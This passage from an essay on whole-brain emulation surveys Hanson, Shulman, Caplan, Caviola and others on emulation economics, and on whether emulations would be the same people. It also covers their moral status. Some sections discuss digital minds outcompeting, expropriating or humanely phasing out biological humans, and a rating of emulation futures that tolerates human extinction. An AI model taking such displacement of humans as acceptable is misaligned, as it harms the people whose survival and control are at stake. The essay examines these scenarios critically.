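This describes the beginning well, but owners who live off their capital fall behind owners who reinvest it. If a woman spends 5% of her wealth each month while the economy doubles monthly, after a year she is about 2,200 times richer, but her share of the world's wealth has fallen by nearly half. Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied in large numbers to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage."

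Differences in speed would weaken human control further. Hanson expects a typical emulation to think about 1,000 times as fast as a human. If a human parliament debated a bill for a week, that emulation would experience about 19 years before the vote. Human shareholders could still hold most of the votes in a firm run at that speed, but they would learn of decisions long after the managers who made them had retired.

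### Copies that act as one

Hanson's emulations mostly pursue their own interests and deal with one another by contract. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that groups of copies willing to die for a common aim, which he calls superorganisms, would outcompete Hanson's emulations.

A superorganism's main advantage is that it can delete its members without resistance. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored, so a superorganism would save a worker's state at its best moment, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. A worker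 who cared about her own survival would try to avoid both arrangements. Where wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computers, and the losers could no longer afford to run.

Frequent deletion would also keep the group loyal. Copies' values can diverge as they have different experiences, but there is little time for this if each copy works briefly and is then replaced by another from the same file. A government could test one person's loyalties exhaustively and then staff its army, police and civil service with copies of that person. Shulman notes that there could be one such copy to watch each of the other residents, which might protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

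He illustrates the military danger with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace after building new computers from the spoils. The example leaves out any biological humans living in the attacking country. Nine in ten of them would also die, and nobody could restore them from a file, so a superorganism would be dangerous even to humans on the winning side.

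Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. In both evolution and human organisations, loyalty is strong within small groups, such as a team or a firm, and much weaker across a nation. Copies that learn different jobs adapt to them, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single template therefore loses a lot of innovation. He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains, because an emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself. He accepts that emulations trained for the same work would cooperate somewhat more easily.

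Hanson's reply is convincing for an economy with working courts, where contracts can serve the purpose that devotion serves in Shulman's account. It is weaker for war, since no court enforces contracts between hostile states. Shulman's argument doesn't require superorganisms to be the best employers everywhere, because if one country gained a large military lead by using them, others would be under pressure to copy it or submit.

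Shulman also sees a possible benefit. Rival superorganisms could set up joint inspection teams of members copied from each side, who would be regularly restored to an earlier state so they could not carry secrets home. Such teams might make it possible to enforce treaties that no state would trust today. They could even lead to a singleton, a single authority able to solve the world's most important coordination problems. Its value to humans would depend on who was copied to run it, so Shulman recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence.

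Computer security matters even without superorganisms, because an emulation depends on computers as humans depend on food and land. An attacker who broke into a data centre could fill it with copies of himself, who would help him break into the next. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time were easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the software, which would make emulation safer if the computers running it were secure but might make it more dangerous if they were not.

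Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden and give the first uploads a bigger lead. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) shows how this could happen. His model generated 100,000 possible histories from guesses about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. In the model, emulation has an even chance of arriving before 2064 if it ever arrives, though Sandberg says to treat that date with great caution.

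The order in which the required technologies arrive is more informative than the date. If computing power arrives last, the first emulation will be slow or very expensive, and society will have had years of warning from work on animals. If neuroscience arrives last, the breakthrough may come when a million dollars already buys enough computing for hundreds of emulations, or billions in some model runs. Sandberg assumes that emulations begin to compete with human workers at about a million dollars each. The possibility of a sudden arrival deserves attention because researchers still lack good ways to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, and computers can keep improving while that problem remains unsolved.

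### What the forecast takes for granted

Hanson's forecast depends on emulations arriving while other kinds of AI are still far from human ability. In 1994 he based this expectation on his impression from nine years of AI research. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations appear. In a talk with the same title, Hanson said that researchers with at least 20 years in AI typically told him their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in that time, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

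This assumption was defensible in 2016 but looks weak in 2026. The 1994 essay lists novel-writing, mathematics and contract law as work early uploads could do, because these jobs require little contact with the physical world, and it predicts that programmers will face competition before janitors do. AI systems trained largely on text now draft contracts, write software and contribute to research mathematics, while nobody has convincingly emulated a fruit fly.

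Experts expect the same order. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. Participants considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median estimate of 88%. But they gave a brain simulation only a 15% chance of being the first digital mind, against 50% for a system based on machine learning. And 89% thought that no digital mind was likely to arrive before AI that matches humans in every domain. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, but that bias seems unlikely to have made them pessimistic about emulation in particular.

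If AI arrives first, the argument about wages still works, but now AI undercuts the emulations. Suppose AI software drafts contracts for $1 an hour. An emulated lawyer who costs $10 an hour to run can't get work, however little she asks for herself. Early emulations could cost far more than that. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed on 14,000 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, an hour of brain time in it would cost over $3 million.

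Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. By his reasoning, there may be no such era if AI comes first. AI could still speed up the research needed for emulation, as some survey participants pointed out, and people might want emulations of themselves or their relatives for reasons unrelated to jobs. Those emulations would be a small group joining an economy that others already ran.

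The forecast also assumes weak regulation. In his book, Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with few rules, partly because simple assumptions are easier to analyse. Regulation would make a large difference. If the law in the earlier example set a minimum wage of $50 an hour for emulations, copying would stop at 20,000 lawyers and each emulation would keep $40 of every $50 it earned. Shulman doubts that a country could keep such a law, because a rival that permitted unlimited copying might double its economy every few weeks and soon have overwhelming power. But his objection depends on the growth rate that Caplan disputes. If emulations raised growth by a few percentage points a year, governments would have decades to negotiate, as they do over taxes and trade. Hanson thinks strong global limits on copying are possible but would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

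A comfortable human retirement depends on emulations respecting human property. Hanson argues that groups who live and trade together rarely rob one another. He gives the example of short people, who don't kill tall people because they would worry about which group would be next and because they have close friends who are tall. In his book, he adds that many emulations would be slow retirees living on savings, so a legal system that let fast workers seize human wealth would threaten them too.

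Caplan replies on Econlib that emulations live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that even if each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40% per human year. His figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and the risk would be about 18%, so humans would still be more likely than not to lose everything within four years. Caplan invented the 0.5% figure, and the risk need not be the same for each generation, since a legal system that has lasted a thousand years may be sturdier than a new one. He doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks owners would select emulations for docility. But he is right that an arrangement that seems very stable to fast emulations could collapse within the lifetime of the humans who depend on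 it, and *The Age of Em* concedes that instability would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

### Descendants or replacements

Hanson insists that he is forecasting this world, not recommending it. He told Gizmodo that before people can decide what to try to change, they need to know what is likely to happen if they do nothing. Yet in his book he repeatedly calls emulations the reader's "descendants" and writes very little about biological humans. Caplan objects that his own descendants will be biological humans, and that by choosing that word Hanson settles a philosophical question he claims to avoid.

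Caplan then asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best) (Econlib, 2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the age of emulations, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing further. He lowered this to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after that age began.

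Caplan replied that this treats human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that reaction with his scores. Caplan wrote that an infinite population of emulations would not make up for the loss. Hanson answered in the comments that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He also mocked the idea that only creatures made of the right atoms can matter.

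The point about size doesn't answer Caplan, who objects to how much Hanson values emulations relative to human survival. On Hanson's numbers, reaching the age of emulations is thirty times as good as human extinction is bad, so he would prefer a future with emulations and no humans to one with humans and no AI. Hanson's point about atoms is stronger. Caplan can dismiss an infinite number of emulations only because he thinks they feel nothing. If their lives are as rich as human lives, it is very hard to argue that all of those lives together matter less than the survival of one species.

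But even someone who values emulations as highly as humans has reasons to reject the score of 4.9. It ranks outcomes regardless of how the humans died. Killing eight billion people would wrong each of them, and creating eight billion others would not undo that, just as a murderer can't make amends by having a child. A slow decline through low birth rates would be very different. Hanson also expects most wages in his world to go to copies of about a thousand people. Almost nobody alive today would be an ancestor of any of these workers, though they might reasonably be called humanity's descendants.

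The successors might also stop resembling the people they came from. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but eliminates what humans value. Shulman worries that competition would force emulations to adopt any alteration that raised output, even one that risked insanity or a change of values. Hanson is more optimistic, saying that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and that subsistence wages have been normal for most of history. Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. By Hanson's own account, competition would favour emulations who value life even when it is hard, so their contentment, even if real, would be poor evidence that other people would be content in their place.

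Humans might also give up power without being forced to. Lucius Caviola, one of the two researchers behind the survey, argues that people could come to see digital minds as deserving freedom and grant them rights to own property, earn wages and take part in politics. An emulation would want these things as much as its original did. Once digital minds held most of the wealth and power, they might notice that the resources needed to keep one biological human happy could support many digital minds. They could reach this conclusion even with entirely human values. As an illustration, Caviola imagines a group of people for whom good lives would cost society a trillion dollars in total. He suggests that society might choose to phase the group out humanely, though he does not endorse the policy.

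The survey gives some reason to doubt the early steps of this story. Its participants expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited ten years after the first digital mind, but their answers concerned a machine-learning system, and people may be more sympathetic to an emulation of someone they knew. Courts could also grant rights before the public supported them. It is also unclear what would make the process "voluntary". Each grant of rights might be freely chosen and fair in itself without anyone ever voting on whether biological humans should continue, and people who accepted every step could still have refused the result if asked about it at the start.

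Caviola lists several reasons why digital minds might keep humans around anyway, including gratitude to their makers, respect for law and the kind of interest people take in rare species. If resources were abundant, keeping humans would use only a tiny share of them. He also raises the possibility of separate jurisdictions, with biological humans governing Earth and digital minds governing the rest of the reachable universe. Emulations might be reluctant to accept that division, since their originals came from Earth and many would have family there.

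## Emulations as a continuation of human lives

People who regard emulation as a continuation of human life think an emulation is the original person, now running on chips instead of neurons, so it keeps that person's name, relationships, property and duties. It would remember the original's wedding, know the children's names and expect to own the original's savings, and on this view it would be right to consider the marriage, children and savings its own. Blackford and Broderick (2014), in the collection *Intelligence Unbound*, describe uploading as a way for people to become machines "while remaining ourselves". The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, imagines future grandchildren asking why their grandparents refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded, and concluding that bad philosophy killed them.

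Some arguments that an emulation would continue a person's life overlook the difference between being exactly like someone and being that person. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, reason that if people have no souls, and a simulation works exactly as someone's brain does, then it captures that person's complete identity. But "identity" can mean either exact likeness or being the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Someone who believes in continuation therefore needs a theory of what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one.

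### What makes someone the same person

Psychological theories, which go back to John Locke, hold that people survive as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way, with earlier mental states causing later ones. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that this favours uploading because an emulation's mental life would resemble the original's and result from it, much as your mental life today resembles and results from yesterday's. Biological theories hold that a person survives only if their brain or living organism does. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough.

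Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a woman's brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say she had lived, and the survival of the other half as well can hardly amount to her death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which one person can have with two successors. Michael Cerullo, of the Carboncopies Foundation, proposed in 2015 that identity itself can branch, so that the woman continues as both people.

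These theories give different verdicts on four ways of making an emulation.

| Theory | The scan destroys the brain | The scan leaves the original alive | The scan destroys the brain and two copies run | Gradual replacement of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The person survives as the emulation | Both qualify, so the theory needs a tie-break | Both copies qualify, so the theory needs a tie-break | The person survives |
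| Biological continuity | The person dies | The person survives in the old body, and the emulation is someone new | The person dies, and both copies are new people | Disputed |
| Closest continuer | The person survives as the emulation | The person survives in the old body | The copies tie, so the person survives as neither | The person survives |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues twice | What matters continues twice | What matters continues |
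| Branching identity | The person survives as the emulation | The person survives as both | The person survives as both | The person survives |

Biological theorists can disagree about whether a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain, because many things outlast their parts. A ship whose owners replace the planks one by one seems to remain the same ship, and perhaps a brain could turn to silicon in the same way. Psychological theories usually deal with duplicates by adding a rule that a person survives only if there is no rival claimant. This rule has the odd result that a woman who wakes as an emulation after a destructive scan is the person who was scanned if she is the only copy, but not if a technician in another building has started a second one.

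### One neuron at a time

Chalmers's argument for survival begins with a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, no neurons are left. Dave after one month is surely still Dave, Dave after two months is the same person as Dave after one, and so on to the end. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the man with the silicon brain is Dave. Anyone who denies this must say that one of the steps killed him, but each step could replace as little as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

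Someone could survive each of a series of small changes without surviving all of them. If doctors removed 1% of Dave's memories each month without replacing them, he would seem to survive every step, but a psychological theorist would hardly say that he was still there after 100 months. Gradually replacing his brain with silicon parts is a more convincing case of survival because he loses no memories or abilities and may be awake throughout. Assuming that silicon parts can support consciousness, Chalmers argues that Dave's experience forms a single continuous stream, which he considers a very strong reason to think that one person has lived through the whole process. A sceptic could still say that Dave gradually fades away. Chalmers answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and it would be strange to conclude that this is slowly killing everyone.

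He then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds would be different. In the extreme case, the doctors replace the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading, and Dave apparently survives that too.

Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. This time the scan leaves Dave unharmed, and an emulation wakes up next door. The biological Dave, whom Chalmers calls BioDave, goes home to his friends and possessions. The emulation, DigiDave, seems to have no right to either. If DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, killing BioDave would not turn DigiDave into Dave. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, finds this argument decisive and thinks that anyone who chooses destructive uploading commits suicide. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET,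 a think tank on emerging technologies, objects that Chalmers had already made this argument. He adds that Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement, where the prospects of survival are best.

Danaher is right about the exchange, but the omission matters less for emulations made from scans of dead brains, which is how people plan to make them. Replacing neurons one by one would need tiny robots that could each learn and take over a neuron's behaviour, and nobody knows how to build them. Chalmers's argument therefore supports survival through a scan only if its last step holds, the step from very fast replacement to replacement all at once. He thinks this is the best step for pessimists to attack. His own instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan, though he would be happy to undergo gradual replacement.

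### Whether speed matters

In their chapter of the same collection, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both methods, arguing that whatever makes instant uploading doubtful also makes gradual uploading doubtful. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene also think that people would survive either both methods or neither, but they expect people to survive both. Weber sets out their reasoning in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a human brain would take about 1,000 days. If that is safe and instant replacement is fatal, replacement must become fatal at some speed in between, and any choice of that speed looks arbitrary. Wiley and Koene make the same argument about distance. An emulation may wake up far from where the brain was, but even a silicon neuron that replaces a living one sits a few thousandths of a millimetre away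 from it.

Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for all sorts of ordinary objects. Your car survives having a worn part replaced, but if a mechanic scraps every part overnight and builds the same model from new ones, he gives you a different car. Weber thinks the underlying reason is causal. In slow replacement, the remaining parts keep the object going and help determine the state of the new ones, so the object largely brings about its own later condition, which philosophers call immanent causation. If all the parts change at once, the cause lies outside the object, in the mechanic and his plans. For the same reason, someone who put every grain of a crumbled Michelangelo statue back in place would have made a replica. On this account, a person could sensibly accept gradual replacement and refuse a scan.

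The argument depends on people lasting through time in the way that cars and statues do. Chalmers observes that whether a ship with new planks is the same ship seems partly a question of words, while whether I will wake up tomorrow does not. Someone who thinks survival depends on psychological continuity could add that the emulation's memories come from the original's brain, and ask why it should matter that they passed through a scanner. Weber has shown that the two methods differ in a way that could matter to survival. That is enough to answer Wiley and Koene, though it doesn't prove that the scanned person dies. His view still counts against the hope of surviving through the only kind of emulation that engineers have planned in detail.

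### Continuing as two people

Optimists can also answer the argument about BioDave and DigiDave by accepting that both have an equal claim to be Dave. Chalmers considers this their best reply. The case then resembles Parfit's, except that a scanner replaces the surgeons, and Dave's relation to each man contains what matters in survival. Cerullo goes further and holds that Dave's consciousness continues wherever his psychological structure does, so he survives as both men. An article published by Carboncopies applies the idea to someone who is awake during a harmless scan. On the branching account, this person's stream of consciousness divides, and the branch in the brain has no stronger claim to the person's past than the branch in the computer. Many people would instead say that the original stream stays in the brain while a new one begins in the computer.

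BioDave may be drinking coffee while DigiDave is not. If both are Dave, then by the rule applied to Chalmers from one month to the next, they are also identical to each other, which is absurd. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* offers a way out by distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. "Dave" would then name a type with two tokens. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading a person is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, so that one person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as one particular thing, and concludes that Chalmers can't defend uploading without giving up that view. It is also unclear whether people could accept the comparison, since a novel loses nothing when one copy burns, but BioDave would still fear dying in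 a fire if DigiDave were safe on a server.

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that supporters of branching also disagree about what it means to delete a copy. Some believe that each branch becomes a separate person at once, so an employer who deletes a copy after an afternoon's work has killed someone. Hayworth thinks a person consists mainly of memories, which might make it permissible in some circumstances to end a branch whose memories persist elsewhere.

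Cerullo and Parfit would give a patient much the same advice before a scan, that there is no more reason to fear it than an ordinary operation. On Cerullo's view, the patient can say "that will be me", which many people would find comforting. But this view requires a notion of identity that doesn't follow the usual rule, and Parfit can reassure the patient without it.

### Uploading as a bet

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) asks whether a sensible person would upload without knowing whether the inventor Ray Kurzweil or the philosopher John Searle is right. Kurzweil expects uploaded people to live on with far greater powers, while Searle thinks computers only shuffle symbols and understand nothing. Agar models the choice on Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God even if his existence is unlikely. If Searle is right, uploading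 is a new way to commit suicide, whereas people who refuse stay alive in either case. Agar therefore thinks that even someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil should refuse. The same argument applies to a person who is sure that emulations would be conscious but doubts that her emulation would be her.

Whether uploading is a good bet depends largely on how good a life one would have without it. Agar expects that by the time uploading is available, medicine may have given people healthy lives of a thousand years in their own bodies. If we count death as zero and each year as equally valuable, uploading with an 80% chance of survival is the better bet only if it offers more than 1,250 years. Many people would want much more than that before accepting a one-in-five risk of dying at once. But for a patient with a year to live, the threshold is fifteen months. Agar concedes that someone about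 to die of cancer has little to lose, but doubts that such people will be typical candidates. At present they are, since those who pay to have their brains preserved intend it to happen after they die. They give up money and perhaps some peace at the end of their lives.

Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide action, because it would forbid too many acts, such as driving to work. This defeats Agar's claim that anyone who isn't certain should refuse to upload, but not his more careful claim, which concerns a risk of about 20% and allows that a tiny risk would be worth taking.

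### What informed people believe

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. Those who held a psychological theory of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%. In a later survey, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 40.1% favoured death and 35.2% survival. Support for surviving a brain scan would probably be lower, because the teletransporter at least produces another living body.

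People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful. In the spring of 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, to complete a survey. The 22 who replied included researchers, clinicians, managers and investors, and most had over a decade of experience. One question asked their view of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that the emulation was complete and as good as possible. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer from the imagined perspective of someone who had signed up.

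Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73%) at least leaned toward expecting emulation to be a revival with continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be a revival, and one was unsure. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier.

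The respondents were a small group with a stake in the subject, and several of the survey's authors work for organisations that preserve people or study how to do it. The authors expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists. Nearly a quarter of respondents did not expect emulation to provide survival, and their dissent is more informative than the majority view because the group had every reason to hope for survival. An earlier survey of cryonicists, who favour freezing people after death, found that only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

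Practitioners' expertise helps more with what a scan must capture. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and their strength, rather than molecular details. If they are right, a good enough scan could preserve what psychological theories require for survival, though a biological theorist could agree and still hold that the patient died.

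Asking an emulation whether it continues the original person's life wouldn't settle the dispute. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be upset to learn what it was. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who seem unchanged after gradual uploading, the belief that it kills them will come to seem slightly ridiculous. Opinion may well change in this way, but the friends and relatives would seem just as unchanged if gradual uploading did kill people.

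### Marriage, property and convictions

Families and courts would have to decide how to treat an emulation before philosophers agreed on whether it was the original person. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, separate the question "Will I go on existing?" from the question of whether other people should give an emulation the original's roles, rights and duties. They argue that collective belief largely settles the second question, as it settles who is prime minister. Tibetan Buddhists accept the fourteenth Dalai Lama as the reincarnation of the thirteenth, so he holds his predecessor's position. Bamford and Danaher expect people to accept an emulation more readily if it has more of the original's memories, looks and acts like the original, and wakes soon after the scan, before friendships lapse and people get used to the death.

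Bamford even claims that there is no truth about personal identity beyond what people believe. That is hard to accept from the patient's side. If a man's experience ends permanently on the operating table, his neighbours can't bring him back by believing that his emulation is him. But marriage and ownership are human institutions, and a legislature can decide how they apply to emulations without knowing whether the original person survived.

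Suppose a man with terminal cancer chooses a destructive scan, and three years later his emulation wakes and asks for his wife. If the emulation is a continuation of his life, she was never a widow, and if she has remarried, she has two husbands. Under present law, he died when his brain irreversibly stopped working, and his death ended the marriage and left her a widow.

In England and Wales, a court can declare a missing person presumed dead, which ends the marriage. The marriage stays ended if that person turns up alive, even though nobody doubts that they are the same person. So even proof that emulations are their originals would not oblige the law to restore their marriages. A sensible rule would end the marriage at the scan and let the couple marry again if both wished. It would protect a woman who regards the emulation as only a likeness of her husband, and a couple who believed in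 continuation would lose little by having to remarry.

Property is harder because more people have a claim on it. If the law counts the man as still alive through his emulation, his will never takes effect, his life insurance should not pay out, and his children may never inherit. If it counts him as dead, his heirs own everything and the emulation owns nothing. People already pay for brain preservation, and Chalmers notes that suitable insurance can cover the cost. But life insurance pays because the holder is dead, so a customer who also hopes to get his house back needs the law to count him as dead when the policy pays and as alive once his emulation exists.

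A trust could get round the contradiction. The man could leave money for trustees to hold for any emulation of him, much as people provide for grandchildren who are not yet born. His gift would give the emulation a claim to the money whether or not it was him. The law would have to recognise emulations as people who can benefit from a trust. It would also have to limit these trusts, because if the rich all left their fortunes to their own emulations, nobody else would ever inherit that wealth. Many legal systems already restrict how long a trust can tie up property, and some, such as France's, reserve part of an estate for the children.

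Now suppose the man was serving a life sentence for murder. If the emulation is the murderer, the conviction stands, and releasing it would offer an escape to any prisoner who could afford a scan. If it is someone new, keeping it in prison punishes an innocent person for a crime it only remembers. Criminal courts usually treat punishing the innocent as the worse mistake, which is a reason to release it. But an accurate emulation would have the murderer's temper and grudges. A court could supervise it for that reason without deciding whether it is the murderer, as courts supervise some dangerous people who are not being punished.

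Whether or not the law treats an emulation as the same person as the original human, it should apply that decision to both benefits and burdens. An emulation that claims the original's house on the grounds that it is the same person should not be able to escape the original's mortgage, or punishment for a murder the original committed, by claiming to be someone new. This problem is worse when there are several copies, since each could claim the whole house but might object to serving the full prison sentence.

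### Moral status without a past

An emulation could have full moral status even if it were not the same person as the original, because moral status depends on what a being is like now. A newborn baby continues nobody's life, and hurting it is no less wrong for that. Killing Chalmers's imaginary twin would be murder even though the twin is not Chalmers. Similarly, DigiDave, an emulation of Dave, might have no right to Dave's house or friends, but if he is conscious and thinks as Dave does, he might still have as strong a claim as Dave not to be tortured, owned or deleted.

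Pigliucci's conclusion that uploading is suicide therefore does not justify employers in treating emulations as property. It may even mean that people owe them more. If the man with cancer died in the scan, the company that ran the emulation created a new person with a dead man's memories, no money and a strong attachment to a woman he had never met. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument that makers have special duties to the artificial beings they create would then apply to the company. Before starting him, it should at least have made sure that he would have somewhere to live, some means of support and someone to tell him the truth about his position.

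## Emulations as new people with equal rights

People who regard emulations as new people think emulations should have the same moral standing as any other adult, whether or not their originals survived the scan. Most arguments for this view hold only if emulations are conscious, and its supporters can disagree about how likely that is.

### No relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza give the most direct argument. They start from the premise that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They add that some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant respect, and conclude that those beings deserve about as much consideration as humans do.

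Hardly anyone would reject the demand that a difference in moral status rest on some relevant difference between the beings, since without it ethics would be arbitrary. Opponents of racism and sexism have long made the same demand. The other premise is harder to defend because philosophers disagree about whether reason, the capacity to suffer or something else gives a being moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't take sides, but they argue that only psychological and social properties can matter directly. What a brain is made of matters only if it affects how its owner thinks, feels or relates to others.

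One of their reasons is that no influential modern secular theory of moral status holds otherwise. The other is that good science fiction about robots, sentient spaceships and simulated people leads readers to care about how the characters think and feel, whatever their bodies are like. That is weaker evidence, because a novelist can decide that a robot has feelings. The same paper describes a Disneyland stage show in which Honda's robot ASIMO danced and kicked footballs. Afterwards, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot its head off, though he assumes it feels no more than a laptop does.

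The conclusion covers only some possible artificial beings, so someone still has to show that it covers emulations. This is easier to show for emulations than for any other machine. An accurate emulation of a woman has her memories, her sense of humour and her fear of death. Anyone who grants her full moral status but denies it to the emulation can't justify this by saying the emulation lacks intelligence, plans or attachments. They would have to cite another difference, such as consciousness, material, origin, species, social ties or the fact that an emulation can be copied.

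Unlike humans, emulations can be copied, and some people think this makes their lives less precious. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that engineers could make artificial beings as unique and fragile as humans. That supports their conclusion about possible beings, but it doesn't answer the objection for emulations, since each of them is a file. Schwitzgebel and Garza also suggest that if one person splits into five and someone kills one of the five after ten minutes, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a person who never split. On the other hand, an artificial twin with a thousand years ahead of her may lose more by dying than an eighty-year-old woman with ten. These cases are about how bad a particular death is, and they give no reason to think that torturing or owning a copy is acceptable, because a backup doesn't reduce the copy's pain.

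### Substrate and origin

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) compares prejudice in favour of carbon-based minds to racism. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky) develops the idea into two principles. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came to exist.

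Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the principle about origins by pointing out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. How a being came about can matter indirectly. If a medical procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child would have a different status from other children, but only because it had no mind. A child born without a brain through natural causes would have the same status as that child.

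Someone who thinks that silicon can't feel anything could accept both principles and still deny that emulations have any moral status, because neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious. But anyone who accepts the principles and agrees that an emulation feels as its original did can't dismiss it because it is a machine or because a company made it.

Applying these principles requires a natural mind to compare with the artificial one. Most artificial minds have no such counterpart, so it is hard to say what equal treatment would require, but an emulation can be compared with the person whose brain it emulates. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) accept that treating a very alien digital mind differently from a human need not be discrimination, but they say this reasoning does not apply to whole-brain emulations. The match is closest when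 an emulation runs at about human speed and has no copies. Speed and copying raise problems about votes, debts and punishment that the principles don't settle.

Schwitzgebel and Garza accept the principle about substrate but hesitate over the one about origins. They think social relationships, including the one between a being and its maker, may directly affect moral status.

### Species and belonging

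Many people would say that humans have full moral status because they are human. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that "it's a human being" is a real reason to favour someone, whereas "he's white" is not. In reply, Clarke and Savulescu suggest in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) that "it's a human being" sounds compelling to humans because they are human themselves, much as "he's white" may sound compelling to a white supremacist.

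Most philosophers who appeal to species therefore explain why it matters, for example by pointing to the sophisticated thinking of ordinary adult humans. They can extend full status to infants and severely impaired adults as members of the same kind. This makes being human sufficient for full status, but an opponent of equal rights for emulations must show that it is necessary. Clarke and Savulescu describe an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a chimpanzee acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. It seems wrong to give this "superchimp" a lower status than the child because its parents were chimpanzees. The boundaries between species are also unclear, and some hybrids belong to no species. An emulation has no cells or genes, so a biologist might not count it as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but it would have the abilities that were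 supposed to make membership important.

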